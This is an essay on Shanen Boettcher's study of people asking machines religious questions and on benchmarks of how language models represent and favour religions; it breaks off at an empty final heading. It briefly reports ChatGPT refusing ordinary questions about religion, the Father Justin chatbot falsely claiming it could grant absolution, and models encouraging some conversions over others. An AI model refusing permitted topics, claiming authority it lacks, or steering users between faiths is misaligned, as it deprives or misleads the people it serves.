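# Shanen Boettcher's case for involving faith traditions in AI development

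## Boettcher's background and his study of people asking machines religious questions

Shanen Boettcher, a former Microsoft general manager who left the software industry for some years to study religion, argues that religious communities should have a hand in how artificial intelligence develops. People already ask machines for directions and facts. He thinks they will also ask what happens after death and how to tell right from wrong, and that the answers will affect what some of them believe. In his view, religious communities therefore have an interest in finding out how their faith appears in those answers and in helping to shape them. His own evidence comes mainly from a small study in the summer of 2020, in which 32 people put such questions to voice assistants, chatbots and a search engine and then talked with him about the experience.

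Boettcher had worked in technology for about 25 years when he returned to university in 2016. He had been a product manager at Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, and had worked for the consultancy Accenture. For most of that career he was a general manager of product management at Microsoft, according to *Shanen Boettcher*, a profile published by AI and Faith, an interfaith association he helped found. The profile also lists a master's degree in religions and education from the University of Warwick. He then moved to St Andrews in Scotland to work with Eric Stoddart, who writes on surveillance and religion. He received his doctorate in 2023 and joined the AI company AI21 the same year. Springer published his book *Artificial Intelligence and Spirituality* (2026), which is based on his doctoral research.

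### When information becomes knowledge

Two groups of scholars had each studied half of Boettcher's subject. Researchers in human-machine communication knew a good deal about how people treat machines as persons and defer to them, but they had mostly watched people ask about news, weather, driving directions and encyclopedia facts. Theologians had studied where believers get their worldview. Helen Cameron and colleagues, for instance, distinguish four "voices" in a community's theology, from its official texts to its everyday practice. But theologians had mostly left technology out or told believers to keep away from it. Boettcher wanted to know whether the communication researchers' findings hold when people ask machines about religion. He explained this and his terms to the podcast host Gretchen Huizinga in an interview available as the Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 78*.

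Boettcher defines religion as the structure that a group provides through sacred texts, history, teaching and practice. He defines spirituality as the way individuals make meaning of what they encounter in life, shaped by family, friends and experience. He thinks the two overlap almost completely. For the study, he defines artificial intelligence as a machine that appears intelligent to the person using it. This definition is broad enough to include a loudspeaker reading out a prepared answer, as long as the listener finds the exchange intelligent.

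Boettcher uses "religious information" to mean the answers a person receives to questions of meaning, morality, origins and death. This information becomes "religious knowledge" when the person makes decisions or acts because of it.

When a participant heard one of these answers and told Boettcher that she really needed to go back to church, he treated her remark as a sign that information was turning into knowledge. He gave the same weight to people's plans for a deeper conversation with their families about what they believe. On his definition a decision is enough, so if she had made up her mind, she had gained knowledge even before going to church. But her remark doesn't show whether she had. People can say they ought to go back to church, as they say they ought to exercise, without having decided to do it, and she was speaking shortly after using the machine, to the man who built it.

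The definition also leaves open what she would be acting on. If the answer reminded her of sitting in a pew beside her mother, and the memory was what moved her, it is unclear whether religious information became knowledge or the machine happened to bring up something she already knew. Boettcher's claim is modest enough that it doesn't depend on settling this. He told Huizinga that he was looking for clues, and that he believed he had seen the early stages of a change that the sessions were too short to show in full. He would also have accepted the opposite result as a valid finding, if participants had called the answers gibberish or said that a machine was the wrong place to look for them.

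### The sessions

Boettcher ran the sessions by video call. He described them in *No Really, Ask Me Anything*, an early report for AI and Faith written while he was still analysing the transcripts. Linda Kinstler (2021) described her own experience as a participant in *Can Silicon Valley Find God?*, an essay for the New York Times.

The 32 participants were Jews, Christians, Muslims, Buddhists, Hindus and people with no religion. Boettcher gave them the same ten "big questions", which grew out of his earlier work at Warwick on how to teach children about religion. Some were about a person's own life, such as how to achieve happiness and why there is evil and suffering. Others were about how to know right from wrong and how to treat other people. A few were about matters beyond the human world: how everything came about, whether there is a god and what happens when we die.

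Participants put these questions to a voice assistant, a chatbot reached by text message, a chatbot on a web page, and an internet search. Boettcher had collected the answers beforehand from websites claiming to represent each worldview. He knew each person's affiliation and arranged for about 60 to 70 percent of the answers to agree with it. A Christian would get six or seven Christian answers, a couple from other traditions and perhaps one from a nonreligious point of view. This mixture let him see how people reacted when a machine's answer contradicted their views. Participants rated the answers from 1 to 7, and afterwards he interviewed each person for an hour or two.

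From her computer, Kinstler asked an Amazon device 800 miles away in Boettcher's Seattle home whether humans are special among living things. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had trouble reaching Boettcher's script and at first gave its stock reply that it wasn't sure. After some coaxing it answered, in effect, that animals, plants and even objects have souls, but that the divine essence of the human soul sets people above the rest. Kinstler, who is Jewish and only occasionally observant, rated this a 3 because she doubted that humans belong above other living things. A Google Home device then offered her the Golden Rule as a guide to treating others, and she rated it highly.

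The study had thirty-two participants in six groups, or about five per group if the groups were even, so one person answering differently would shift a group's result by almost twenty percentage points. Each participant asked only one or two questions on each interface, because asking all ten on every device would have taken too long. That leaves between five and ten exchanges for, say, Hindus using text messages. There were also only three or four answers per participant from outside that person's own tradition, roughly a hundred in total across every religion, question and device in the study.

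Most comparisons between religions are therefore not possible, and Boettcher makes few of them. Neither the early report nor the podcast interview gives the ratings. His findings, drawn from long interviews with 32 people, are best read as evidence of which reactions occur at all and how people explain them.

The participants also don't represent the general public. Kinstler volunteered because she was curious about the subject, and the others who agreed to spend an afternoon asking a machine about God were presumably more open to the idea than most people. AI and Faith says the dissertation is about people in the Pacific Northwest, though at least Kinstler was well outside the region.

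### Reactions to the answers

Participants anthropomorphized the devices, treating them as if they had human traits, and did the same with the companies behind them. Someone who got an answer from an Amazon Echo would reason that it came from Amazon, that Jeff Bezos probably believed it, and that it made sense because people at Amazon are very logical. Participants interpreted answers from Google's device differently because they had a different idea of Google. They did this even though Boettcher had told them clearly that he had made the simulation himself. This is one of the stronger findings, since knowing the real source should have discouraged guesses about Bezos. It also fits earlier research by Andrea Guzman and Heidi Campbell. Kinstler reports that Boettcher was surprised at how many people anthropomorphized straight away. In the later Beatrice Institute interview, he said he had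 expected it, though in a shallower form.

Boettcher compared some of the participants' reactions to reading a horoscope. When an answer clashed with their views, participants looked for a reason they in particular had received it, and some concluded that they must already have had doubts in that area. According to the AI and Faith report, people who had come to trust a device like Alexa responded more warmly to the exchange, while people who were wary of a device were also wary of what it told them about religion.

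The answers repeatedly brought back unexpected memories. People recalled something their grandmother or father used to say, and often became emotional if that relative had died. Others remembered going to church with their parents. Boettcher noticed that people showed emotion in the interviews mainly when these memories came up, and he took this as a warning, because people in that state are open to influence. He told Kinstler that algorithms should not be left to feed people whatever goes with the ads they click when the subject is religion.

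The study had no comparison group that heard the same lines from a person or read them on paper, so its results don't show how much the machine contributed to the mood. A grandmother's saying printed on a greeting card might have the same effect. The warning still holds, because a company could exploit the mood even if its device didn't cause it.

The nonreligious participants entered this emotional state more readily than the others. Several had grown up in religious families and no longer practised anything, and the answers brought back the language of their childhoods. Boettcher heard longing in their reaction. "There's something that is wanted here," he told Kinstler. He may be right, but these were probably no more than three or four people in a group of about five, and someone who hasn't heard a phrase for twenty years may react to it more strongly than someone who hears it every week,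 without wanting the religion back. Boettcher called the group atheists when he spoke to Huizinga, while Kinstler called them "nones", a broader label that includes people who simply belong to no religion. The difference matters because a lapsed churchgoer's nostalgia is weak evidence of how a lifelong atheist would respond.

Boettcher also found deference, a tendency to accept an answer as true because it came from a machine. Participants told him that an answer must be right, that somebody had thought it through, and that they might just not understand it fully. He found this odd because they also wanted the devices to be helpers and subordinates. He suspects that newer systems make the deference worse, because a page of search results shows its sources, ranking and advertisements, while an AI-written answer is a single block of text that feels like *the* answer. This is his impression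 from trying Microsoft's Bing. Although his study included a search engine, he reports no such comparison from it.

The evidence for deference is weaker than the evidence for anthropomorphism. Kinstler, with her 3 out of 7, did not defer. Boettcher's own early report also contains a rival explanation. He cites a 2003 experiment by Nicole Shechtman and Leonard Horowitz on how people behave when they think they are talking to a computer, and suggests that his participants were more forgiving with a machine because they felt no need to compete with it or convince it that it was wrong. A person who lets a doubtful answer pass may believe it or may see no point in arguing with a machine, and it can be hard to tell which from an interview.

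His most hopeful finding is that people felt free from judgement. They were less embarrassed to ask a machine than a person a basic or awkward question about religion, even though they knew companies track what people do online. Many wanted to put the device into "Buddha mode" or "Jesus mode" and question it about a faith they would hesitate to raise with a neighbour. People also took no offence at answers that contradicted their own beliefs. Boettcher connects this with research on topics people avoid in conversation, including a 2007 study by Marcel Harper. According to Boettcher's summary, the study found that religious people often avoid discussing religion with the nonreligious. In the AI and Faith report, he suggested that chatbots and voice assistants might be useful for education, counselling and missionary work, but cautioned that it was too early for definite conclusions.

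The sessions weren't private, which complicates this result. In Kinstler's session, Boettcher was on the call, holding devices up to the camera while she questioned them. If people felt unjudged with a researcher watching, the effect may well be stronger when they are alone, or they may have found Boettcher easy to talk to.

A later study with different participants, *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), had a similar finding. It looked at possible AI aids to prayer, and one participant expected to share things with the system that she found hard to tell other people. She thought her prayers would be more honest as a result. The study also recorded fears that Boettcher's participants don't seem to have voiced. One person worried about misleading or "cult-like" influences, and another worried that prayer would turn into asking advice from a conversation partner that is not God.

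Participants preferred phones to the other devices, and texting in particular. They found texting, the plainest interface, the most useful and the most intimate, apparently because they already text their friends. Some Muslim participants thought a phone could help them keep up the five daily prayers at work. Computers felt like office equipment. Voice assistants divided people sharply, and many distrusted them as listening devices, although Boettcher pointed out that phones have microphones too. The set-up may explain some of the lack of enthusiasm for voice assistants, since Kinstler used hers through a webcam and had trouble getting it to answer.

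Nobody in the study, man or woman, wanted to hear a male voice. Participants called it bossy, too authoritative and dictatorial. The religion scholar Robert Geraci had given Boettcher reason to expect a different result, at least among Jews, Christians and Muslims, who have mostly encountered male voices in their scriptures and clergy. Such a consistent result is some evidence even in a small sample. But Huizinga objected that companies have made female voices the default for years, so people may prefer what they are used to, and Boettcher granted that it was a good question. He leans towards an explanation from earlier research, that people want an assistant to be subordinate to them and associate that role with women.

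### After the session

According to the publisher's description of Boettcher's book, AI has the potential to exercise "significant influence" on spirituality and personal worldviews. His interviews support that potential, but they show little about how large the influence is or how long it lasts, because he never went back to ask whether anyone had returned to church or had the family conversation. He has named this follow-up as the obvious next study.

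A follow-up might not have found people more religious. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, cite experiments by J. C. Jackson and colleagues in which exposure to robot preachers weakened religious commitment. Robot preachers are very different from text messages, and the two results could both be true. Still, someone could leave a session intending to go back to church and find months later that getting answers from a phone had made church seem less necessary.

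The technology has also changed since 2020. Boettcher's participants had ten set questions with prepared answers. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write replies to requests, will take any question and any number of follow-ups. Boettcher told Huizinga that he expects people to go deeper and feel safer as a result. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examines what he could only simulate, people using such models in their own lives to think about meaning, morality and faith. The research it reviews raises a concern similar to his own about deference, that users may grant spiritual legitimacy to a statistical system.

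## How religions are represented in AI systems, and why he wants their communities to act

Boettcher advises religious leaders to be "proactive" by finding out how their faith appears online and in AI systems, and by offering experiences of their own there. He gave this advice briefly near the end of the Beatrice Institute interview, after explaining most of his reasoning earlier. In his view, people take questions of meaning to machines and feel safer asking a machine than a person. He believed his 2020 sessions showed that people also tend to accept the answers. Those answers depend on what is online about a religion and on what the developer allows the system to say. Religious organisations have largely failed when they tried to restrict access to information and technology, and he expects attempts to steer people away from AI to fail too, given how quickly hundreds of millions of people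 took up ChatGPT.

The first premise has better support now than it had in 2020. Researchers at the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), a group from four American religious universities, searched WildChat, a collection of more than 800,000 conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University who leads the group's research, told the podcast host DZ Kalman in an interview for Sinai and Synapses that people wanted personal guidance in five to seven percent of the questions the researchers looked at. For example, they asked how to find happiness or what to do after a year of mistakes.

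Boettcher's argument is weakest where it moves from the failure of restrictions to the need for engagement. A community that can't block a technology can still advise its members not to use it for certain things, and members often listen. Observant Jews, for example, don't use their phones on the Sabbath, even though the phones still work. Kalman made a similar point to Wingate, suggesting that it may be a bad idea to ask AI life questions at all. Wingate doesn't ask AI such questions himself, but he said this may be "a luxury belief", since he has a family and a congregation to turn to. He worries about lonely people who have neither. This is a better reason for engagement than Boettcher's, because people without a congregation won't hear a religious leader's advice not to ask AI.

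### What a model can learn about a religion

Boettcher uses the four voices of Helen Cameron and colleagues to describe where believers get their theology. Suppose people in a Catholic parish ask what happens when we die. The normative voice is Scripture and the catechism, which teach judgement, heaven, hell and purgatory. The formal voice belongs to those who interpret these texts, such as a priest explaining purgatory at a funeral. The espoused voice is what parishioners say they believe, perhaps that a grandmother is in heaven watching over them. The operant voice is what they do, such as asking the priest to say a Mass for her, which makes most sense if she is still in purgatory.

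A model trained on web text probably reflects much of the normative and formal voices, because religious bodies publish their scriptures, catechisms and sermons. It picks up the espoused voice from people who post in forums, who may be angrier or more devout than ordinary worshippers. The operant voice is likely to be the least represented, since few people write about acts such as lighting a candle. The web also contains many opinions from outsiders and former members, which don't fit easily into any of the four voices. Boettcher didn't sort training text this way in the interview.

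He cautiously suggested that technology or AI might count as a fifth voice, but then said he hadn't really argued for adding one and that Cameron's group would probably place such influences inside the operant voice. He claimed more firmly that religious information people get through technology would affect them, given how much time they spend using it. How AI is classified matters less than whether it passes on a community's existing beliefs or changes them.

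There is some evidence that the mixture is uneven. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) reviews a study in which models relied disproportionately on Abrahamic traditions when answering moral dilemmas. In another study, researchers had models simulate debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often whether the debate was in Arabic, English or Russian.

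Boettcher told Huizinga that when he built his simulation, answers were easier to put together for some faiths than for others. He didn't say which faiths were easier. Wingate has since described a similar difficulty with benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. At a webinar described in *AI and Benchmarks* (Wadsworth, 2026), he said that benchmarks are easier to build for a tradition with a clear hierarchy of doctrine than for one with many internal perspectives, and that far less work exists on Buddhism and Hinduism. But he also told Deseret News that he had expected a single Baptist view and a unified Catholic one, and that his Baptist and Catholic colleagues corrected him.

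This makes it hard to say who may speak for a tradition. The websites Boettcher used for his own answers only claimed to represent each worldview, and he addresses his advice to religious leaders, who mostly supply the normative and formal voices. A bishop checking a chatbot against the catechism might mark its statement that someone's grandmother is in heaven as an error, although many parishioners would say the same thing as the chatbot.

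Two of the books Boettcher recommended to Huizinga take opposing views on this. Meredith McGuire's *Lived Religion* treats spirituality as something individuals make part of their lives, partly by working out what to do with teachings from a patriarchal institution. On her view, no office could certify that a machine had got a religion right. Donald Carson's *The Gagging of God*, in Boettcher's summary, is about whether Christians should simply go back to Scripture and find the answers there. Someone who agrees with Carson could still want a chatbot to quote the Bible correctly, and so could accept Boettcher's advice to check how a faith appears in AI systems. They would have more reason to reject Boettcher's advice to build new religious experiences, because it draws effort away from teaching the text.

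Other people are already building religious chatbots. Davis, Cotter and colleagues (2025), in *God(bots) and Authority*, searched app stores and the web for them using 32 religious and spiritual keywords. In their preliminary findings, developers present the bots as assistants, as avatars of a religious figure, or as "angels" with access to higher knowledge. A developer can do any of this without a religious body's approval. Wingate names a Latter-day Saint bot from a private foundation and a Catholic one from a private group, and he expects few people to use such products compared with the big companies' models. If he is right, communities would do more good by examining ChatGPT than by building their own chatbots.

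### "Buddha mode" and the risk of manipulation

Boettcher hopes AI can help people learn about other faiths, as the participants who asked for a "Buddha mode" wanted to do. In his AI and Faith article, he cites a 2004 study by René Dailey and Nicholas Palomares, who found that people avoid fewer topics in close relationships. Someone without a close Buddhist friend may therefore never ask a Buddhist about the afterlife, but might ask an AI on their phone.

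The quality of that lesson depends on how much space the tradition gets. Michael Graham, who runs a benchmark of AI answers about Christianity, complained at the webinar that models give each religion 75 to 125 words in a multi-faith answer. He calls the result an illusion of religious literacy. His alternative, "principled pluralism", draws most of the answer from the tradition in question, then offers historical, sceptical or comparative views if the user wants them. This is close to what Boettcher's participants asked for, but someone still has to decide which members of a tradition write its part of the answer.

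Boettcher also hopes that chatbots might draw people back to faith, which is in tension with his warning about manipulation. The feeling of safety that would help a missionary is the same feeling that he says gives a machine "great power" to guide or manipulate people. Huizinga remarked that a potential cult leader would find Boettcher's results very interesting. His warning is about feeds driven by advertising, but a church's chatbot can also exploit a lonely person's memories. One reasonable test is whether users know who is behind the answers and have asked for them. A "Jesus mode" that the user switches on passes this test, but a general assistant that quietly nudges a grieving user towards one church does not.

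Another danger is that AI will only confirm what people already believe. Wingate imagines a Latter-day Saint parent who wants a child to get only the faithful Latter-day Saint answer about death, while a Jewish or atheist family wants its own. His Deseret News interviewer, Jane Clayson Johnson, asked whether this would produce AI silos like those in the media. Wingate thought it entirely possible and said he was glad that models still bring in a variety of perspectives. Boettcher's participants responded well to answers from other traditions, but they had volunteered for a study of religion. A company whose product learns a user's affiliation has less reason to include answers the user didn't ask for.

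### Do developers keep religion out?

Some time after ChatGPT's release, Boettcher told Huizinga that OpenAI had chosen to have it avoid religion. When asked about religion or even existential matters, he said, it would often reply that it was only a demonstration and didn't discuss such things. He believed that the information was in the model and that OpenAI was "quarantining" it. Huizinga answered that she had asked ChatGPT about the Gospel and received a solid Christian answer. He joked that her questions might be too good-natured to cause trouble. Neither had kept count, so the exchange shows only that ChatGPT didn't always refuse.

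Later tests suggest that outright refusal is no longer the main issue. In 2025, for The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, Graham's team put seven of the most-Googled questions about Christianity to seven platforms and had the answers graded by hand. Answers from DeepSeek and Perplexity broadly guided readers towards Christian faith, those from Grok, Claude and Llama guided them away, and those from Gemini and GPT-4o gave roughly equal space to different faiths. The Gospel Coalition attributes the differences to the companies' alignment teams, who shape a model's behaviour after its initial training, reasoning that the platforms' technology and training data are similar. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the outputs, as none of the companies had opened its training process to the testers.

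Wingate agrees that models usually respond graciously to direct questions about religion, but he complains that they rarely mention it unprompted. He doubts that anyone chose this behavior. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidelines for how their models should behave hardly mention religion. Boettcher's premise about what developers allow should therefore also cover what they never considered. This helps his cause, since a company is more likely to fix an oversight than to reverse a policy.

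### The consortium's tests

The consortium released its first results in May 2026. Boettcher is not an author of its two papers on model behaviour, but they do roughly what he told religious leaders to do, on a large scale. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked whether models mention religion when it might help with a question that doesn't mention it. They call a systematic failure to do so "omissive bias".

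They began with 343 questions, 205 of them from WildChat and the rest from Latter-day Saint, Jewish, Baptist and Catholic contributors. They then surveyed 1,125 US adults, each of whom rated ten questions. Respondents imagined one ordinary person asking another the question, and rated whether they would expect the answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was around 3, or "maybe". The researchers kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' behaviour. They asked 27 models each question once, and another model judged the answers. Any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader earned full credit.

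On average the models scored 0.084, meaning they mentioned religion in about 13 of 150 answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that people expected religion in 59 percent of answers about grief, while the models mentioned it in 16 percent. On personal ethics, such as whether friends may lie to each other, the figures were 45 and 5 percent.

Much of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the questions. They picked the 150 on which models and people differed most, and they had told the models that filtered the WildChat questions to keep only those where religion probably should be part of a strong answer. The full set of 343 questions is the fairer test. The models generally left religion out of those answers too, and their behaviour correlated only weakly with people's expectations (r = 0.257). So the models do omit religion, but the headline percentages overstate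 how often this would happen in ordinary use.

The scoring also produces some odd results. Asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years, and Wingate and colleagues fault it for not mentioning creation narratives. They present its answer to the person who had made many mistakes in the past year as containing no religion, although it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". A slide from CEFE-AI (2026) shows a long answer about happiness earning 5.0 because it refers to Buddhism. Boettcher wants communities to know how their faith appears, but counting mentions doesn't measure the quality of what appears. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to measure quality later.

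The researchers' main interpretation is also shaky: they argue that models treat religion as a philosophical topic and neglect it as a practical help with grief or marriage. This would fit a shortage of the operant voice, but grief was one of the topics on which the models mentioned religion most, and Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) puts the rate for existential and metaphysical questions at only 3 percent. The paper lists grief among the higher-scoring themes in one place and among the lowest in another, though the two descriptions may refer to different sets of questions. Until the researchers resolve this, their interpretation remains a hypothesis.

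Axios reports that the results of the representation test covered 14 models, fewer than the 27 in the paper. Grok 4.20 and a Mistral model came first and ChatGPT 4.0 came last. Most models scored close to 0.1, or about 15 answers out of 150, so small differences in rank mean little, but Grok scored clearly higher. Wingate considered whether other companies suppress religion and Grok's maker doesn't, but he said he had no evidence of this and that chance was perhaps the more likely explanation.

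The second paper, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), measures whether models favour particular religions. The researchers had a simulated user tell 20 models that they had always belonged to one religion and now felt drawn to another. The test covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious categories, including atheism and agnosticism. A judge model scored the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and six people who checked a sample of 28 largely agreed with its scores. For each religion, the researchers then subtracted the average score for leaving from the average score for joining. A positive result means that the models encouraged joining that religion more than leaving it.

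Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism came out highest on average, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism lowest. DeepSeek told an atheist drawn to Sikhism that this was a move towards meaning and community. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jew drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about failed prophecies and the psychological cost of leaving. But the models often disagreed, and there was no three-quarters majority among them for nine of the 14 categories. According to Deseret News, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most even-handed model on this test and Grok 4.20 the least. Grok 4.20 was also the model that mentioned religion most, so a community that asks only for more religion in the answers could get more favouritism too.

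Israelsen and colleagues don't call every asymmetry a bias, because religions differ in what they demand of members and whether they accept converts. Wingate is blunter in interviews, saying that anyone could list grievances about any religion, that models do this for Jehovah's Witnesses, and that the right amount of bias is zero. He has a point about consistency, but the study scored encouragement, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the warning was unfair or the other religions were treated too leniently.

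Wingate's guess about the cause supports Boettcher's advice. Early models were badly antisemitic and Islamophobic, researchers exposed this, and companies largely corrected it. Wingate suspects that nobody checked for bias against Jehovah's Witnesses, so the influence of hostile online commentary went uncorrected. If he is right, scrutiny reduces bias, but it may go to the groups that need it least, since Catholics have a university in the consortium and the highest score, while Jehovah's Witnesses have neither. Checks also need to be repeated, because when Wingate's group put about 1,300 questions on Latter-day Saint history and doctrine to successive models, accuracy sometimes fell sharply from one version to the next.

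### When an answer should mention religion

Many people who ask a chatbot about a failing marriage don't want to hear about prayer, and companies may reasonably fear that these users would take it as proselytizing. The consortium's survey doesn't show whether users would welcome such answers, because it measured what people would *expect* in a conversation between two people, not what they would *want* from a machine. Non-religious respondents gave the questions moderate scores, but an atheist can expect a neighbour to mention God and still find it tiresome.

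Wingate and colleagues reply that they want models to bring up religion when it is relevant, not in every answer, and without assuming that the user is religious. Wingate would be content with a closing sentence that offers religious perspectives to anyone interested. He also argues that leaving religion out isn't neutral, since suggesting a therapist and a friend but never a rabbi implies a view about who can help. This argument is persuasive for questions about grief, where the offer adds only one line and a congregation might bring meals, but much less so for questions about the age of the universe.

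A model could give more relevant answers if it had information about the user. The consortium tested models with no user history or profile, which Wingate compares to asking a librarian who has never met you. It plans to study personalised answers next. If a user's profile shows that they are Jewish, a model could suggest a rabbi rather than an imam. But it could also stop mentioning other religions, so that only people who already thought to ask for "Buddha mode" would get it.

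## The moral values that faith traditions could bring to AI

Boettcher tells religious leaders to find out how their faith appears in AI systems, but he has not published a list of religious values for AI or said which of a faith's teachings developers should adopt. His comments on ethics are mostly about how to judge a system. In his early report for AI and Faith, he wrote that he wanted an ethical framework based on people's everyday experiences with AI, including how they feel while using it and how it affects their decisions, rather than on reviews of source code, privacy reports and corporate mission statements.

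Boettcher's 2020 sessions show the value of his approach, since reading Alexa's code would not have revealed that its answers could remind someone of a dead grandmother's sayings. But some harms don't show up in anyone's experience. If an algorithm unfairly refuses someone a loan, that person may get only a polite letter, and the pattern appears when someone compares thousands of decisions. Boettcher's approach therefore works better alongside technical audits than in place of them.

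He also told Kinstler that one of AI's basic functions is to create groups and categories "and then to do things with those categories". He said religions have traditionally worked the same way, because people are either in the group or out of it. The comparison is awkward for someone who wants religious communities involved in AI. But there is at least one difference, which is that people shut out by a church usually know which church did it and why, while few people know what categories an advertising system has put them in.

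Boettcher warns against letting ad clicks decide which answers people get to the big questions. This comes closer to a moral rule, but it doesn't depend on theology, so an atheist could agree with it.

### The case made by AI and Faith

Other members of AI and Faith have made a fuller argument. David Brenner, a retired risk-management lawyer, started the group in Seattle in 2017. He told Gretchen Huizinga, who sits on its board, that he had found a book about AI ending the human era in his church's library and thought the idea silly until he saw the names of Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the back cover (Beatrice Institute, *Transcript for Episode 84*). After successful programmes at two Seattle churches, one beside Amazon's campus, the network grew to almost 80 people by 2021 and 130 by 2023. AI and Faith lists its concerns as the worth and dignity of every person, social justice and community,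 and liberty and choice. It is an educational nonprofit and doesn't lobby.

Brenner complains that AI raises life's biggest questions "in isolation from the people who've been asking those questions for 4,000 years". As examples, he gave Kinstler the biblical stories of the Fall, which is about whether people can know too much, and the Tower of Babel, which is about whether they can try too hard. He also drew a more practical lesson from the Fall, telling Huizinga that if people can use a tool for harm, some will, however good the tool is.

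When Brenner approached two large mosques near Seattle, they were already well ahead of him in thinking about AI. Yasmin Ali, a computer scientist who helped found the Muslim Association of Puget Sound, told Kinstler why the subject mattered so much to their members: "People of color are being profiled, Muslims are being profiled." Robert Geraci, the religion scholar, complained that the US government was about to spend heavily on AI, while people who understand culture, literature, art and religion were left out of the funding and had no part in deciding what to build.

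Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI raises moral questions about what people are worth and how to treat them.
2. The people who fund and build AI answer these questions, whether or not they mean to.
3. Religious traditions have long experience with the same questions, and AI affects the billions of people who belong to them.
4. Religious people, and people who study religion, have little part in the decisions.
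5. Developers, funders and governments should therefore bring them in.

Kinstler gives a good example of the second premise. The chief ethics officer of a major technology company told her that the team had chosen its principles by polling employees about their most cherished values. When Kinstler asked where the employees got those values, the officer deflected.

The conclusion is less clear than the premises, because "bring them in" can mean three things. Developers might consult religions for their useful moral reasoning, which is Brenner's main point. They might listen to believers because AI affects them, as Ali's example suggests. Or religious institutions might get a formal say in how governments and companies control AI. Someone can accept either of the first two claims and reject the last. Geraci's complaint supports only a version of the first, since an atheist professor can understand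 religion.

### Do religions have useful moral reasoning?

Four thousand years of practice doesn't guarantee that faith traditions will give good answers. Brenner credits a religious revival with helping to produce the movement to abolish slavery in America, but slaveholders quoted the Bible too. He acknowledges the problem, and told Huizinga that believers should engage from a position of "equal corruption", bringing some wisdom but not necessarily better behaviour. His lesson from the Fall is sound, but security engineers also assume, without relying on Genesis, that people will misuse their products.

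The traditions also disagree. Brenner says that the group's Jewish and Muslim research fellows largely agree on a law-based foundation for ethics, while he describes his own Christianity in terms of grace and love. Thomas Arnold, who works on robot ethics at Tufts, belongs to a research group that compares Buddhist, Christian and Islamic ideals of compassion. He said at Harvard Divinity School's *Humanity Meets AI Symposium* (2025) that people need to set out these ideals first, because they will affect what anyone accepts as "compassionate AI".

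Members of the same tradition disagree just as much. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025), a law article from Emory University, describes an online discussion about whether AI can replace a rabbi. One reader with no rabbi nearby took comfort in chatbots, and another believed that Jewish teaching forbids AI altogether.

Religious reasoning can still be useful despite these disagreements. Moral philosophers disagree just as much, and companies still hire them. A developer can borrow a distinction from Catholic or Buddhist ethics without accepting the doctrine behind it. Disagreement is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to give an AI a single set of values. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach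 AI right from wrong* (2026). It's hard to see how to average a religion that teaches that people have souls with one that teaches that they don't.

### Who gets a voice, and who gets a say?

Ali's point is the strongest of the three. The Emory article cites a study in which GPT-3, an early large language model, produced violent text 66 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Muslims. Muslims have a claim to be heard about this whether or not Islam is true. But any other profiled group has the same claim, and it doesn't make an imam the right person to speak for everyone the system treats as a Muslim.

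A formal say in governance needs much more justification. Laws bind people of every religion and none, so they need reasons that nonbelievers can accept. A Baptist may support a privacy law because God made human beings in his image, but a legislator has to offer an atheist some other reason. Brenner replies that secular ethicists also start from a worldview, usually an Enlightenment belief in fairness and respect, and that everyone should state their values openly and compare them. He is right that everyone starts from some set of beliefs. But his argument supports including believers in the discussion on the same terms as everyone else, not giving their institutions special authority over the result.

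AI and Faith's own values pass the test easily, because hardly anyone opposes dignity, justice or liberty, but agreeing on them settles very little. Huizinga made a similar point to Brenner when she said that such values cause no argument until people disagree or stand to lose something. If a dying patient asks a chatbot about assisted suicide, people will appeal to dignity to argue both for a full answer and for a refusal.

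Religious groups also have something to gain. Kinstler writes that the mission of AI and Faith and similar groups is "admittedly also one of self-preservation", because they want religion to stay culturally relevant. This motive is a reason to examine each of their requests separately, though it doesn't refute their arguments. For example, ending the profiling of Muslims would protect people who never go to church, while making chatbots mention religion more often may mainly help religious organisations.

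### The friction argument

When Kinstler wrote about AI and Faith, its members wanted to take part in the conversation about AI, but they had no prescriptions for how to build it and no rigid policy goals. A company can include them in that conversation without changing anything it does.

One reply, from the Emory article, is that religious groups can help by creating "friction", a design term for a deliberate obstacle that makes people stop and think before they act. Systems built only for efficiency can leave out people who matter, as when Boston used a mathematical model to calculate school starting times without first consulting parents. Religious groups create friction when they bring in commitments that developers have overlooked, and according to the article they do this in the design of AI tools, in ethics and in regulation.

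The clearest example is Father Justin, a chatbot that the organisation Catholic Answers presented as a priest. It began claiming that it could hear confession and grant absolution. Catholics objected, and within 48 hours the organisation's president announced that the character would be a layman named Justin.

Friction worked there because Catholic Answers depends on the goodwill of Catholics, which OpenAI needs much less. The article concedes that the religious initiatives it describes lack enforcement mechanisms and that few religious actors have taken a definite position on concrete regulation. Friction from a religious group could also delay a useful medical system as easily as a harmful one.

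AI and Faith's work has since become somewhat more practical. Its *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*, a joint project with the Institute for Security and Technology, plans teaching materials for evangelical churches in Southern California and for mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. It also plans a website pointing members to public consultations on AI. This would give believers a way to influence policy, but they would still have to decide what to ask for.

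### What the Pope asked for

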